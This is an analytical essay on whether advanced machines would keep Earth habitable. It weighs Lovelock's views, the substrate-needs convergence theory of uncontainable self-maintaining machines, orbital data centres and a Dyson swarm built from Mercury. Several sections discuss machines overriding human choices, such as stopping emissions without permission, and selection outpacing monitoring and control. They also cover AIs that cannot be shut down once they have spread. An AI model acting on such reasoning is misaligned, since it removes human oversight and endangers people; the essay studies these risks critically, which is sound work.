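Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that the Sun's heat would become too much for us in several hundred million years. Recent estimates are longer. Haqq-Misra and Wolf find that Earth's average temperature would pass 50°C in 1.68 billion years if carbon dioxide stayed constant. If faster weathering kept the temperature steady instead, a lack of carbon dioxide would kill most plants in about 1.35 billion years. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) also estimates that life on land will probably last at least another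 billion years, although large random swings in volcanic activity could end it sooner.

These dates would not affect what a machine did this century, or for a very long time afterwards. Lovelock partly conceded this in an interview with Powell (2019), *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*. He said cyborgs would think at least 10,000 times faster than people, so the wait would seem like an eternity to them and they might not worry about it. At 10,000 times human speed, 100 million years would feel like a trillion years.

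His worries about asteroids, eruptions and the warming that people are causing now do not depend on the Sun's slow brightening. These dangers could give machines a reason to keep the planet cool from the start. But the machines would be protecting themselves against an unlikely disaster, and that protection would have to be worth more to them than whatever else they could do with the land.

### Plants, plankton and people

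The organisms that remove carbon dioxide are mostly soil bacteria, plants, lichens and shell-building plankton. Humans don't remove it, and at present we make the planet hotter by burning fossil fuels and clearing forests. Crist writes that it is not at all clear that humans are needed to help control the climate. Appleyard goes further in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, writing that under the Gaia hypothesis, Gaia would carry on without us.

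When BBC Science Focus asked why cyborgs would need people, Lovelock answered that plants have to be there to capture sunlight, while our contribution is "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level". This is hard to reconcile with his belief that cyborgs would be thousands or millions of times more intelligent than us. Machines might need people to build and repair them, but that has nothing to do with the climate. Lovelock also suggested that cyborgs might enjoy having us around, as people enjoy the plants in Kew Gardens, but that depends on their tastes and gives them no practical need for eight billion of us.

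A machine's interest in a cool planet is supposed to protect people, but it could also count against them. A machine that valued the climate for its own survival would want our emissions to stop, and it would not need our permission to stop them. It might only replace our power stations, but it would have a reason to interfere with how we live.

Lovelock did not expect the protection to last. In a later stage, as Powell describes Lovelock's view, cyborgs that need neither oxygen nor water would replace green plants with ones that generate electricity and trees that bear batteries. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," Lovelock wrote. He was inconsistent about how soon. Powell reports that he thought the Novacene might last a billion years, while Appleyard gives the figure as about a century. Lovelock hoped diplomacy could secure a "peaceful retirement" for humans and the rest of organic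 life during the first stage of the change.

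## The view that conditions good for machines would kill organisms

Lovelock's argument depended on machines and organisms needing the same cool planet. Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, who works with him to explain and formalise his ideas, start from the opposite assumption. Will Petillo sets out their theory of substrate-needs convergence in nine steps in *What if Alignment is not enough*, without saying whether he believes it. The steps come down to five:

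1. Machine parts need different conditions from living cells, both in the factory and in use.
2. A population of machines that makes and repairs its own parts will vary, because software learns, hardware changes and no repair is exact.
3. Variants will become more common if their side effects help more parts like them to exist.
4. No control system can detect and correct all of these side effects.
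5. The surroundings therefore drift towards what machine parts need, until organisms can't live on Earth.

The theory covers only machine populations that don't need human labour, so it doesn't apply to today's data centres. Landry estimates that once such a population existed, it would wipe out the living world in less than 500 years.

### Selection without a plan

Suppose self-maintaining factories cover a region and build copies of themselves with small differences. One design happens to dry the surrounding air when it vents heat. Its metal parts then corrode more slowly, so it needs fewer repairs and builds new factories slightly faster than its neighbours. The new factories dry the air too. As this design spreads, the region gets drier, even though none of the factories has the goal of drying the air and their software may even include instructions to protect the local farms.

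This harm would be a side effect, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares describe machines taking resources deliberately. In *Lenses of Control*, a sequel to his summary, Petillo treats the theory as an extension of instrumental convergence. He argues that selection would strengthen machines' tendency to preserve and expand themselves until that tendency overrode their other goals. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, a region can be safe if the machine cares enough about it, but Landry and Ellen think no machine population would keep caring for long enough.

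### Whether selection must beat control

The factory example can test the claim about control. Suppose the air-drying design starts as one factory in a million and multiplies 1 per cent faster per generation than the ordinary design. It would take about 1,390 generations to become as common. Now suppose inspectors find and close a fraction *c* of the drying factories in each generation. The ratio of drying factories to ordinary ones then changes each generation by a factor of

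1.01 × (1 − *c*)

If the inspectors catch only 2 in 100, this comes to about 0.99 and the design dwindles. Control can miss some side effects as long as it removes harmful variants faster than they spread.

Ellen answers that inspection itself favours variants that inspectors can't recognise. For those variants *c* is zero, however well inspection works on the rest. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way. But a side effect that was killing organisms all over the world would be hard to miss, even if its source was hard to trace. Ellen accepts that machines could measure and locally control temperature and pressure, but says they would miss countless subtler conditions. Machines that cared about organisms could also monitor the organisms themselves, and dying forests would be an obvious warning. Whether the machines could act on it in time is less certain, since people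 noticed decades ago that they were warming the planet and are still doing it.

Premise 2 is also weaker for software than for living things. If three copies of a file each have a one-in-a-million chance of an error in a given bit, and a computer takes the majority reading, the chance of a wrong reading is about three in a trillion. Ellen agrees that error correction works well for bits. He doubts that it extends to a large neural network or an automated economy, where the software and hardware keep changing and errors are much harder to define.

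One critic in the discussion of *What if Alignment is not enough* points out that engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and expects a superintelligent AI to do better because it could devote more resources to backups. Landry replies that control fails wherever nobody thought to look. His example is a Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door panel in flight in January 2024, even though Boeing and its regulator had tightened their checks after two earlier crashes. He is right, but the theory depends on faults that help themselves spread, and this one didn't. A missing bolt doesn't cause other aircraft to lose their bolts, and regulators grounded 171 similar planes until inspectors had checked them.

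Petillo's own comparison is with cancer. The immune system suppresses most cells that turn cancerous, but a few escape and kill the body. He leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would do better or worse, and mentions its scale as one reason it might do worse. Elephants are evidence that control can keep up with scale. They have dozens of times as many cells as people, but Lisa Abegglen and colleagues estimated in 2015 that only about 5 per cent of them die of cancer, compared with 11 to 25 per cent of people. Elephants have 20 copies of a tumour-suppressing gene where humans have one. However, they evolved this protection because cancer kills them. Machine parts that spread at the expense of organisms might not harm the machines, in which case evolution would not supply a defence and the machines would have to build one deliberately.

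*Lenses of Control* argues that a low failure rate does not show that a technology's wider effects are under control. Aircraft engineers have become very good at preventing crashes, but have put much less effort into controlling what flying does to society and to the later development of technology. Petillo thinks a superintelligent AI would have the same problem on a larger scale, because a complete model of its effects on the world would have to include the AI itself. Even if such a model is impossible, control can work without one. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without predicting where the draughts will come from. People have also reversed a global side effect that nobody foresaw. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. Petillo could reply that people fixed the ozone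 layer because they need it, and that machines would not need it.

Nobody has proved that control must fail. Petillo calls this premise the main point of disagreement and says a proof is beyond the scope of his summary. Ellen's research proposal *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* (2024) acknowledges that no mathematical theorem yet derives the conclusion from sound premises about the physical world, and sets out to construct one. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which Ellen defines as learning machinery that can maintain itself.)

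Another commenter suspects that any proof would depend on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens. Petillo denies this. If the chance of losing control were the same every year, it would eventually happen. To keep the risk below 10 per cent over Landry's 500 years, the yearly chance could be no higher than about 1 in 4,700. But if the yearly chance started at 1 in 1,000 and halved every year, the total chance over all future time would be less than 1 in 500. So failure is inevitable only if the yearly risk does not fall too quickly. Ellen gives a reason to expect the risk to rise: as a system grows, the ways its parts can interact multiply faster than its ability to track them. This is plausible for a system that grows without limit, but a cautious system could stop growing.

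A commenter argues that an AI that cared about people and believed the theory would shut itself down before it became dangerous. Petillo thinks this might work for an AI still inside a laboratory, but that once the AI had spread around the world, shutting down might make matters worse, because the parts hardest to switch off would survive.

### Oxygen, moisture and radiation

Microsoft has tested servers in an atmosphere that would kill a person. In June 2018, it lowered 864 servers in a watertight, nitrogen-filled capsule 117 feet (36 metres) to the seabed off Orkney, according to RIBAJ's *Microsoft plunges data centers to the bottom of the sea*. Microsoft raised the capsule two years later. Its *Project Natick* reports that the servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land.

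According to press reports at the time, there were eight failures in the capsule. Figures published in 2024 show that six of the 855 servers at sea failed (0.7 per cent), compared with eight of the 135 on land (5.9 per cent). Because there were so few failures, the true failure rate on land could be anywhere from about three to more than twenty times the rate at sea.

The trial also did not show what caused the difference. The two groups had the same components, according to AIwire (2020), but the trial changed the air, the location and the presence of people all at once. Microsoft suspected that the main causes were the nitrogen in the capsule, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and the absence of people who might bump into things. Fortune (2020) reports that the company also lists temperature changes among the causes of failure on land.

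Other evidence suggests that air does matter. Moisture and oxygen corrode metal contacts, and salt or sulphur gases make the corrosion worse. In 2016 Ioannis Manousakis and colleagues studied hard disks in nine Microsoft data centres and found that humidity had more effect on failures than temperature did. In very dry air, static electricity builds up and can damage circuits, so operators usually aim for moderate humidity.

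Even so, about 94 per cent of the servers on land lasted the two years in ordinary air. Nitrogen and the absence of people together saved about 5 servers in every 100. A machine population that benefited this much would be under only modest pressure to avoid oxygen. Microsoft has since shelved the project, according to Tom's Hardware in *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center*.

Machines have a larger advantage with radiation. A dose of about 4 grays (a gray is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram) kills roughly half of people who go untreated. Ordinary chips typically fail after tens or hundreds of grays, and chips made for spacecraft can survive thousands. A single particle can still flip a stored bit, which is one reason servers have error-correcting memory. Machines gain nothing from a more radioactive planet, so selection would not directly favour one, though it might do little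 to stop machines from producing one by accident. Some organisms would outlast the machines anyway, such as the bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans*, which survives about 5,000 grays.

### Keeping the conditions indoors

In *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, Roman Yen summarises Landry's case for a physical conflict between machines and organisms. Carbon compounds generally react between −100 and 500°C and silica compounds between 500 and 3,000°C, so making silicon parts takes far more heat than living tissue can stand. Machines also do better without the oxygen and water that organisms need. Yen concludes that the two would need a barrier between them, and that only the machines could build and maintain it. The barrier would have to hold perfectly forever, because a single pinhole could let through a machine that would multiply until it had consumed everything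 alive.

Chipmakers already work behind such barriers. The air in a clean room has thousands of times less dust than the air outside, and the factory doesn't have to clean the outside air. Microsoft's capsule kept oxygen out in the same way. AIwire reports that it came up still watertight and covered in sea scum, so organisms had been living a few centimetres from conditions that would suffocate a person in minutes.

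A machine economy would need enclosures even if it had the planet to itself. Melting silicon takes a furnace, but computers, as Ellen points out, run best in the cold. No climate suits both, so at least one would have to be indoors.

Enclosure also takes far fewer resources than changing a planet's atmosphere. About 60 tonnes of nitrogen would fill a hall of 50,000 cubic metres, while the atmosphere contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen. If people let all the steel they make each year rust away completely, it would take more than a million years to use up that oxygen. Machines could find faster methods, but machines that removed oxygen from the whole atmosphere would spend resources protecting their competitors' parts as well as their own. Selection tends to favour designs whose benefits competitors don't share, such as a sealed enclosure.

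The pinhole argument depends on what gets through. Outside air dilutes nitrogen leaking from a server hall almost at once, and an escaped robot can't multiply without mines, power and a chip factory. Yen's fear makes sense for machines as compact and self-contained as microbes, since a single one might start a population, but nobody knows how to build such machines.

Enclosures are less effective at containing waste. A clean room protects chips from outside contamination, but it doesn't keep the factory's chemicals out of the surrounding town, and a cooled server hall releases its heat outside. Containing waste takes resources, so a machine that didn't do it would have more left for growth. If organisms do die from a side effect of machine industry, the cause is more likely to be waste than the conditions machines need. This version of the theory requires only that most machines care little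 about what is outside their enclosures, not that they want a hot or oxygen-free planet.

### From different to incompatible

Petillo treats it as uncontroversial that machines are incompatible with biological life. He cites the deadly heat and chemicals used to make silicon wafers and the environmental damage caused by expanding industry. These examples show that some machine conditions would kill a person exposed to them. But species can share a planet even if each would die in the other's habitat, as trout and camels do. Needs become incompatible when both parties need their conditions in the same place, or when one party's habitat expands until the other has none.

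In a comment on Yen's summary, Landry answers that lasting alignment between two agents depends on a shared metabolism. He argues that their interests will converge or diverge depending on how similarly they get energy from their surroundings. This is partly true, since people and cattle both need clean air and people have a reason to keep it clean. But sharing a metabolism also makes organisms rivals, as when two wolf packs in one valley fight over the same deer.

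Yen adds that people would have nothing to trade for the barrier, because machines would surpass them at physical and intellectual work and have no use for human reproduction. A commenter called Linda objects that this merely restates the usual alignment problem, which is that an AI won't care about people unless they design it to. Yen's argument doesn't show that building an AI that cares about them is impossible.

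The theory also goes too far in predicting the end of all biological life. Removing oxygen from the air would kill people and nearly all animals, but many microbes live without it, and Earth had life for more than a billion years before its air held much oxygen. Sterilizing every rock and deep-sea vent would take much more than a dry, oxygen-free atmosphere.

Critics also ask why machines would change Earth when the rest of the solar system is available. The Moon already has almost none of the air or liquid water that supposedly makes Earth bad for machines. Petillo answers in *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian* that people who expect an AI to leave are imagining a single robot that flies away. He compares a large AI system to a player directing many factories at once, who doesn't need to choose between Earth and space. He thinks even this comparison exaggerates how much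 control the system would have over its own parts.

Selection partly supports his view. Machines that leave Earth do nothing to slow the spread of those that stay, just as a field stays full of dandelions when some of their seeds blow into the next one. Ellen says that nearly every machine would have to hold back for people to survive. Machines that wanted to protect Earth would therefore have to police it as well as move out. That might be easier if most of their industry were elsewhere, because they would have fewer machines on Earth to watch and more power than any that misbehaved.

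### Agents made of living cells

If the danger comes from a difference in substrate, agents made of living cells should be safer. When Petillo asks about engineered creatures that do the work of advanced AI, Ellen replies that the theory "would not apply, or only apply to a limited extent". Ellen still worries about what such creatures might do over the long term, and says the original problem would return if they moved their minds into networked hardware.

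Small biological computers already exist. In 2025 the Australian company Cortical Labs began selling a device that grows human neurons on a chip and keeps them alive for up to six months. The neurons need warmth, oxygen and nutrients, as a brain does, but the chip has to be made in a chip factory. Petillo says that in a hybrid, the conflict between substrates continues inside the individual.

In Landry's view, building a machine from carbon isn't enough to make it safe. Yen concludes that computers built from carbon nanotubes would be less toxic to organisms, but might still reduce the oxygen and water around them to protect their standardised parts. They would also compete with organisms for atoms. He mentions chimpanzees, which share most of our biology but have still lost out to us in the competition for resources.

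The example of chimpanzees is evidence against the theory as well as for it. Humans have driven many species to extinction even though those species needed the same air, water and temperatures as humans. A shared substrate evidently gives any one species little protection, although it does give the stronger party a reason to keep the planet habitable for some kinds of life.

Ellen also argues that an AI that moved entirely onto cells like ours would no longer count as artificial. This keeps the theory consistent but makes part of its conclusion true by definition. An AI that wanted to avoid harming organisms could take the theory as a reason to change its substrate, and whether people still called it artificial would not affect anyone's survival.

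### Unequal vulnerability

Different needs also mean that the same disaster can hurt people and machines very differently.

| Disaster | Effect on people | Effect on machines |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Kills and disables them directly | None, until the people who maintain them fall ill |
| Failed harvests | Hunger within months | None, until those people go hungry |
| Long power cut | Loss of pumped water, heating and medical care | They stop as soon as backup power runs out |
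| Solar storm | No direct harm at ground level | Damage to power grids and satellites |

Human diseases can't infect computers, but they can disrupt the human labour that computers depend on. In 2021 outbreaks of COVID-19 closed chip-packaging plants in Malaysia, and carmakers in other countries ran short of parts. As long as machines need human labour, an AI with the goal of staying in operation has a reason to keep people healthy and fed. Self-sufficient machines would not have this reason, because an epidemic would not disrupt them.

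Solar storms can disable machines without harming organisms on the ground. Charged particles from the Sun disturb Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field drives currents through long power lines. In March 1989 a storm shut down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds and left six million people without electricity for around nine hours, though nobody on the ground felt the storm itself. In February 2022 another storm heated the upper atmosphere, and the extra drag brought down about 40 newly launched SpaceX satellites.

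Damage to machines usually harms people before long. Hurricane Maria destroyed most of Puerto Rico's electricity network in 2017, and researchers at George Washington University estimated nearly 3,000 excess deaths over the following six months, though the loss of power didn't cause all of them. Eight billion people can't easily go back to living without machines, even if machines might become able to run without people. Cutting the power to stop a hostile AI would also shut down people's own water pumps and hospitals.

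## The view that machines would leave Earth for space

If machines work better without air and water, they might prefer to leave Earth for space, which has neither. Tipler and Schmidhuber expect this, as did several earlier writers. On this view, people would keep Earth, machines would have the rest of the solar system, and the two would seldom compete for resources.

The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in *On the Future* (2018) that electronic minds would not need an atmosphere and might prefer zero gravity, especially for building very large structures. The roboticist Hans Moravec described a similar split between Earth and space in *Robot* (1999), but he expected people to help create it by taxing and restraining the machine-run companies on Earth, while wilder machines developed in space. Moravec's split would last only as long as people were strong enough to enforce their rules, whereas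 Rees's machines would have their own reasons to leave.

One such reason is sunlight. A solar panel in the right orbit has almost no night, and no clouds or air above it. Google estimates that it can collect up to eight times as much energy as the same panel on the ground, according to Mediasat's *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites* (2026). Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, add that if demand for energy keeps growing at a steady rate, it must eventually exceed all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and further growth would have to happen in space. (Smith works for Blue Origin, which sells rocket launches.)

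Cold is another. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), wanted to explain why astronomers have found no alien civilisations. They assume that advanced civilisations come to care most about processing information, and they use a physical limit on how much a computer can process:

*I* ≤ *E* / (*k* *T* ln 2)

Here *I* is the number of bits, *E* the energy used, *k* Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature in kelvins, measured from absolute zero. Halving the temperature doubles the computing that a joule can power. Ćirković and Bradbury conclude that such civilisations would migrate to the cold outskirts of the Galaxy and stop where matter became too scarce. They would be compact, more like city-states than empires. They might choose to leave younger civilisations alone, because one of these could find an idea they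 had missed.

Machines that left Earth might still compete with us for sunlight. They could compute more efficiently far from the Sun, where it is colder, but they would collect less energy there. Neptune is 30 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. An object at that distance has a temperature about 5.5 times lower, so the limit on computing per joule is 5.5 times higher. But each square metre of collector receives 900 times less light, so it supports about 160 times less computing. Distant orbits would therefore suit machines that had to make their fuel last, while machines that had to compute quickly would do better near the Sun, where their collectors could block sunlight from reaching Earth.

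### Computers in orbit by late 2026

Two companies have already run AI models in orbit. The American start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite in November 2025 carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip made for data centres. Within weeks the company had used the chip to train a language model on the works of Shakespeare, according to Observer's *Starcloud CEO Philip Johnston on Putting the First A.I. Data Center* (2026). Starcloud has applied to launch up to 88,000 satellites and hopes to eventually run a 5-gigawatt cluster.

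Google's orbital computing research project, Suncatcher, put its first prototype into orbit on 1 October 2026. Newcomer's *The New Space Race* reports that the prototype carries four TPUs, Google's own AI chips. By 30 October the chips were running, and a language model on board had answered a prompt from Earth with a haiku. Kiến Thức's *Google dùng tên lửa của Blue Origin đưa trung tâm AI* (2026) reports that Google plans to test two linked satellites in 2027 and launch a larger batch in early 2029 on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket. A New Glenn exploded in May 2026.

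Radiation in orbit looks manageable for computer chips. BestMediaInfo's *Google outlines ‘Project Suncatcher’, a space-based AI data centre plan* gives figures from Google's tests on the ground. Google expects a shielded chip to absorb about 7.5 grays over five years in orbit, nearly twice the dose that kills half of untreated people. The chip's memory began to show irregularities at about 20 grays, and the one chip Google tested to 150 grays did not fail permanently.

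SpaceX has by far the largest plan. In January 2026 it asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company calling this the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all its star's energy. The FCC approved the constellation, called Starmind, on 25 November. Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had opposed it, and the concerns on file included collisions and falling debris, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026).

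No Starmind satellite has flown yet. *The heart of Starmind*, an article on the Nvidia computers that SpaceX will use, gives 2027 as the expected year of the first flight. According to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*, SpaceX's stock-market filing gives 2028 as the earliest date.

According to SpaceX figures reported in Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project*, each satellite would average about 175 kilowatts of computing. A million of them would use 175 gigawatts, or about 1 per cent of what human industry uses now. Their solar panels would cover around 600 square kilometres. Even if every panel sat between Earth and the Sun, they would block only about five millionths of Earth's sunlight.

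### Getting rid of heat in a vacuum

Engadget's *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs are designed for Elon Musk's orbiting AI data* reports that critics of Starmind argue space traps heat inside objects rather than making them easier to cool. They are partly right. On the ground, moving air or water carries heat away from a computer. A vacuum contains nothing to carry it, which is why a vacuum flask keeps coffee hot. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light, so designers pump liquid from the chips to large panels that radiate well.

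The power *P* that a panel radiates depends on its surface area *A* and its temperature *T* in kelvins:

*P* = *ε* × *σ* × *A* × *T*⁴

The constant *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and *ε* measures how well the surface radiates, with 1 as the maximum. Suppose *ε* is 0.9 and the panel is at 60°C, or 333 kelvins. Each square metre of surface then radiates about 630 watts. A flat panel has two faces, so it gets rid of about 1,260 watts for each square metre of panel, and a satellite producing 175 kilowatts of heat needs

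175,000 ÷ 1,260 ≈ 140 square metres

That is roughly half a tennis court of radiator for computers that would fit in a single rack on the ground. At the same rate, Starcloud's 5-gigawatt cluster would need 4 square kilometres.

The published designs are about this size. Engadget gives 1,700 square feet (158 square metres) for each Starmind satellite, while Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives 110 square metres and a peak power of 250 kilowatts. A 110-square-metre panel would have to average about 80°C to shed 175 kilowatts and about 113°C to shed 250. The higher temperature would be a problem because heat doesn't flow from a chip into a hotter radiator. The calculation also leaves out some heat that real panels absorb from the Sun and Earth. So cooling in orbit is possible, but it requires launching a lot of hardware.

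The fourth power in the formula also makes cold places less attractive. A computer at 30 kelvins could in principle do about eleven times as much computing per joule as one at 333 kelvins, but each square metre of its radiator would shed about 15,000 times less heat. To compute at the same rate, it would need more than 1,300 times the radiator area. Ćirković and Bradbury's civilisations would therefore have to be very large or very slow, though slowness may not matter to them.

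### Leaving takes an industry on Earth

Every computer now in orbit was made in a factory on Earth. Starmind will start with Nvidia's chips, and later satellites will probably use chips from Terafab, a $119 billion plant that SpaceX is planning with Tesla. To move to space, machines would also have to start with mines, chip factories and launch sites in places where people live.

Starcloud plans to build 3-ton satellites and expects SpaceX's Starship rocket to carry 50 of them at a time. If Starmind's satellites were as compact, launching a million of them would take 20,000 flights. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, is aiming for 30 launches a day by 2030, and at that rate the flights would take just under two years. At the company's record rate of 165 orbital flights a year, set in 2025, they would take more than 120 years. If the satellites lasted five years, SpaceX would also have to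 replace 200,000 of them every year, so factories on Earth would have to keep making them.

The launches themselves would use little of Earth's resources. A Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, so even 11,000 launches a year would use less than half a per cent of the natural gas people burn now. The mines and factories supporting the launches would use more resources.

Cost also favours building on Earth first. Google projects that launch prices could fall below $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s, and says that launching a data centre would then cost about as much as powering one on the ground. Starcloud's planned 200-kilowatt satellite weighs 3 tons, so launching it at $200 a kilogram would cost about $3,000 per kilowatt. Five years of electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour costs about $3,500 per kilowatt, so Google's comparison is reasonable. But SpaceX's Falcon 9 currently costs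 customers around $4,000 a kilogram, judging by its list price and payload, and at that price the launch would cost about $60,000 per kilowatt. Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, expects orbital data centres to be competitive by mid-2028, but launch prices would have to fall most of the way to $200 a kilogram within two years.

Until that happens, any person or machine that wants more computing soon has a reason to build it on the ground. Orbital computers would add to industry on Earth as long as their parts came from here.

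### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) contains the most detailed plan for an industry that leaves Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach. They calculated that if each probe delivered a self-copying machine weighing 30 grams, the launches would need at most about six hours of the Sun's energy output. To collect that energy, they proposed a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors orbiting the Sun that together capture most of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested the idea in 1960.

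In their design, robots dismantle Mercury and turn half of it into mirrors at about Mercury's present distance from the Sun. The mirrors focus sunlight onto engines or solar cells. A sphere of that radius has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres, and half of Mercury would cover it with 3.9 kilograms of material per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The mirrors need far less, since a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts would be enough.

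The energy for the work comes from the mirrors already in place. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- the robots start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury;
- a third of the sunlight collected reaches Mercury as usable energy;
- a tenth of that energy goes into throwing rock off the planet, at about 9 million joules per kilogram;
- half of the rock is suitable for collectors;
- turning the rock into collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years.

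Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre. The first square kilometre of mirrors would supply 3 gigawatts, about a third of the sunlight that falls on it. A tenth of that power could launch 33 kilograms of Mercury's rock into space every second. In five years this would add up to about 5 million tonnes, enough for roughly 670 square kilometres of mirrors, which would power the next round of mining. Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of it removed in the last four years.

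Armstrong and Sandberg present this as a plan that known physics allows, and don't predict that anyone will carry it out. The plan depends on their assumption that people can automate any task that people can do. They leave some difficulties unresolved, such as how to cool Mercury's core while taking the planet apart. But many errors in the details would matter little, because with growth this fast, halving the efficiency of a step adds only a little time.

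In its later stages the swarm grows about 2.7-fold every year, so a machine that stripped Earth to start with 1,000 times as many panels would finish only about seven years sooner. A patient machine would lose little by sparing Earth and waiting those extra years. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies permanently out of reach. But if the machine were racing a rival, seven years might decide which of them gets the Sun's energy.

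### When Earth would go dark

Earth is outside Mercury's orbit, so a finished swarm would block nearly all of our sunlight. This would be side-effect harm on the largest scale, since it could happen even if nobody wanted anything on Earth. Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, calculates that the loss of sunlight would be too small to matter until about year 27 and would reach a few per cent by year 28, with most of the rest following in the last two or three years. These dates track the dismantling of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years to make and place the mirrors, so the last ones would arrive closer to year 36. In either case, people who waited for the sky to dim before objecting would have very little time.

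Drescher expects Earth's surface to freeze within months and the oceans over centuries. Darkness is more certain than cold, because a swarm has to get rid of heat, and nearly all the energy it captures would eventually leave it as infrared. If that heat went out evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much power as it does today, but plants can't grow on infrared, so people would still run out of food. Earth would freeze if the swarm pointed its radiators away from Earth or used most of its energy to send probes to other galaxies. In either case, a swarm that blocked only 10 per cent of the light would cool the planet by 6 or 7°C, about the difference between now and the last ice age.

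A swarm built just outside Earth's orbit would not block our sunlight, but if its collectors covered the whole sphere and radiated from both faces, their heat would raise Earth's temperature above the boiling point of water.

### The size of the gap

A swarm could spare Earth by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach it. Drescher considers two kinds of gap, a small hole that moves with Earth and a fixed empty band around the Sun. Her figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is 1.4 million kilometres wide. At Mercury's distance, the light that reaches Earth from the Sun's whole disc passes through a patch about 860,000 kilometres across, so both gaps would have to be much larger than she calculates.

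| Kind of gap | Share of the swarm if the Sun were a point | Share with the Sun's real width |
|---|---|---|
| Hole that follows Earth | 0.5 parts per billion | 14 parts per million |
| Fixed band around the Sun | 40 parts per million | 0.7 per cent |

A worse problem with the fixed band is that no orbiting mirror can stay out of it, because every orbit around the Sun either lies in the plane of Earth's orbit or crosses it twice on each circuit. Drescher suggests the band because the collectors could then be simple mirrors that never have to steer.

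The moving hole is still possible. Drescher would have each mirror move aside when it was about to block Earth's light. A mirror could also turn edge-on as it crossed, since a sheet half a millimetre thick blocks almost no light from that angle. The swarm would lose about 14 millionths of its output. That is a tiny share of the Sun's light, but about 30,000 times what falls on Earth, because most of the light passing through the hole misses Earth. Whether a machine would accept the loss depends on how much it cares about anything on Earth.

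The machines would also have to keep maintaining the swarm. Drescher points out that mirrors fail and drift, so a neglected swarm would start to block Earth's light again. If 1 per cent of the mirrors got stuck facing the Sun and nothing cleared them away, Earth would lose about 1 per cent of its daylight.

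## How much energy machine intelligence uses compared with a brain

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Billions of machines of similar ability could run on the energy that industry already uses if each needed no more power than a light bulb. If each needed its own power station, only a few could exist, and they would compete with people for energy from the start. Published comparisons support both possibilities, partly because they measure different things.

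### Running, working and learning

The power a chip draws while running is the easiest thing to measure. Nvidia's H100, the chip in Starcloud's satellite, draws up to 700 watts, as much as 35 brains or seven people. According to *AI energy use*, a page by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, such chips account for only about 40 per cent of the power that AI data centres use. Each H100 therefore takes about 1,750 watts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. But one chip can serve many users at once, and a large model may run across many chips, so we can't infer how much power a machine mind needs from the power one chip draws.

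Comparing energy per task avoids that problem. Someone who spends 20 minutes writing a reply uses about 33 watt-hours (Wh) of food energy, counting the whole body at 100 watts. We can compare this with the electricity a data centre uses to produce a reply of similar quality.

Learning takes energy too. Raising a person to the age of 20 at an average of 100 watts takes about 17.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) of food energy. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites an estimate that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 310,000 MWh of electricity, as much energy as raising about 17,700 people to that age. The estimate leaves out experiments and abandoned models, on which AI companies use many times more computing than on a final training run, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026).

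However, people use much more energy than they get from food while growing up. At the world average of 2,300 watts of industrial energy per person, 20 years take about 400 megawatt-hours, so training Grok 4 used as much energy as fewer than 800 upbringings. A trained model can also be copied, which divides the training energy among the copies. With a million copies, Grok 4's training would come to 310 kilowatt-hours each, or about the energy in four months' food for one adult.

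### How much computing a brain does

Researchers compare chips with brains by estimating how many operations per second a computer would need to match a brain. They usually count floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as multiplying or adding two numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

One way to estimate how much computation the brain does is to count signals. Sandberg reports a figure of about 10¹⁵ synapses (the junctions between neurons), each receiving roughly one signal a second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes one FLOP, reproducing the brain's work takes 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, or 10¹⁷ if each signal takes 100.

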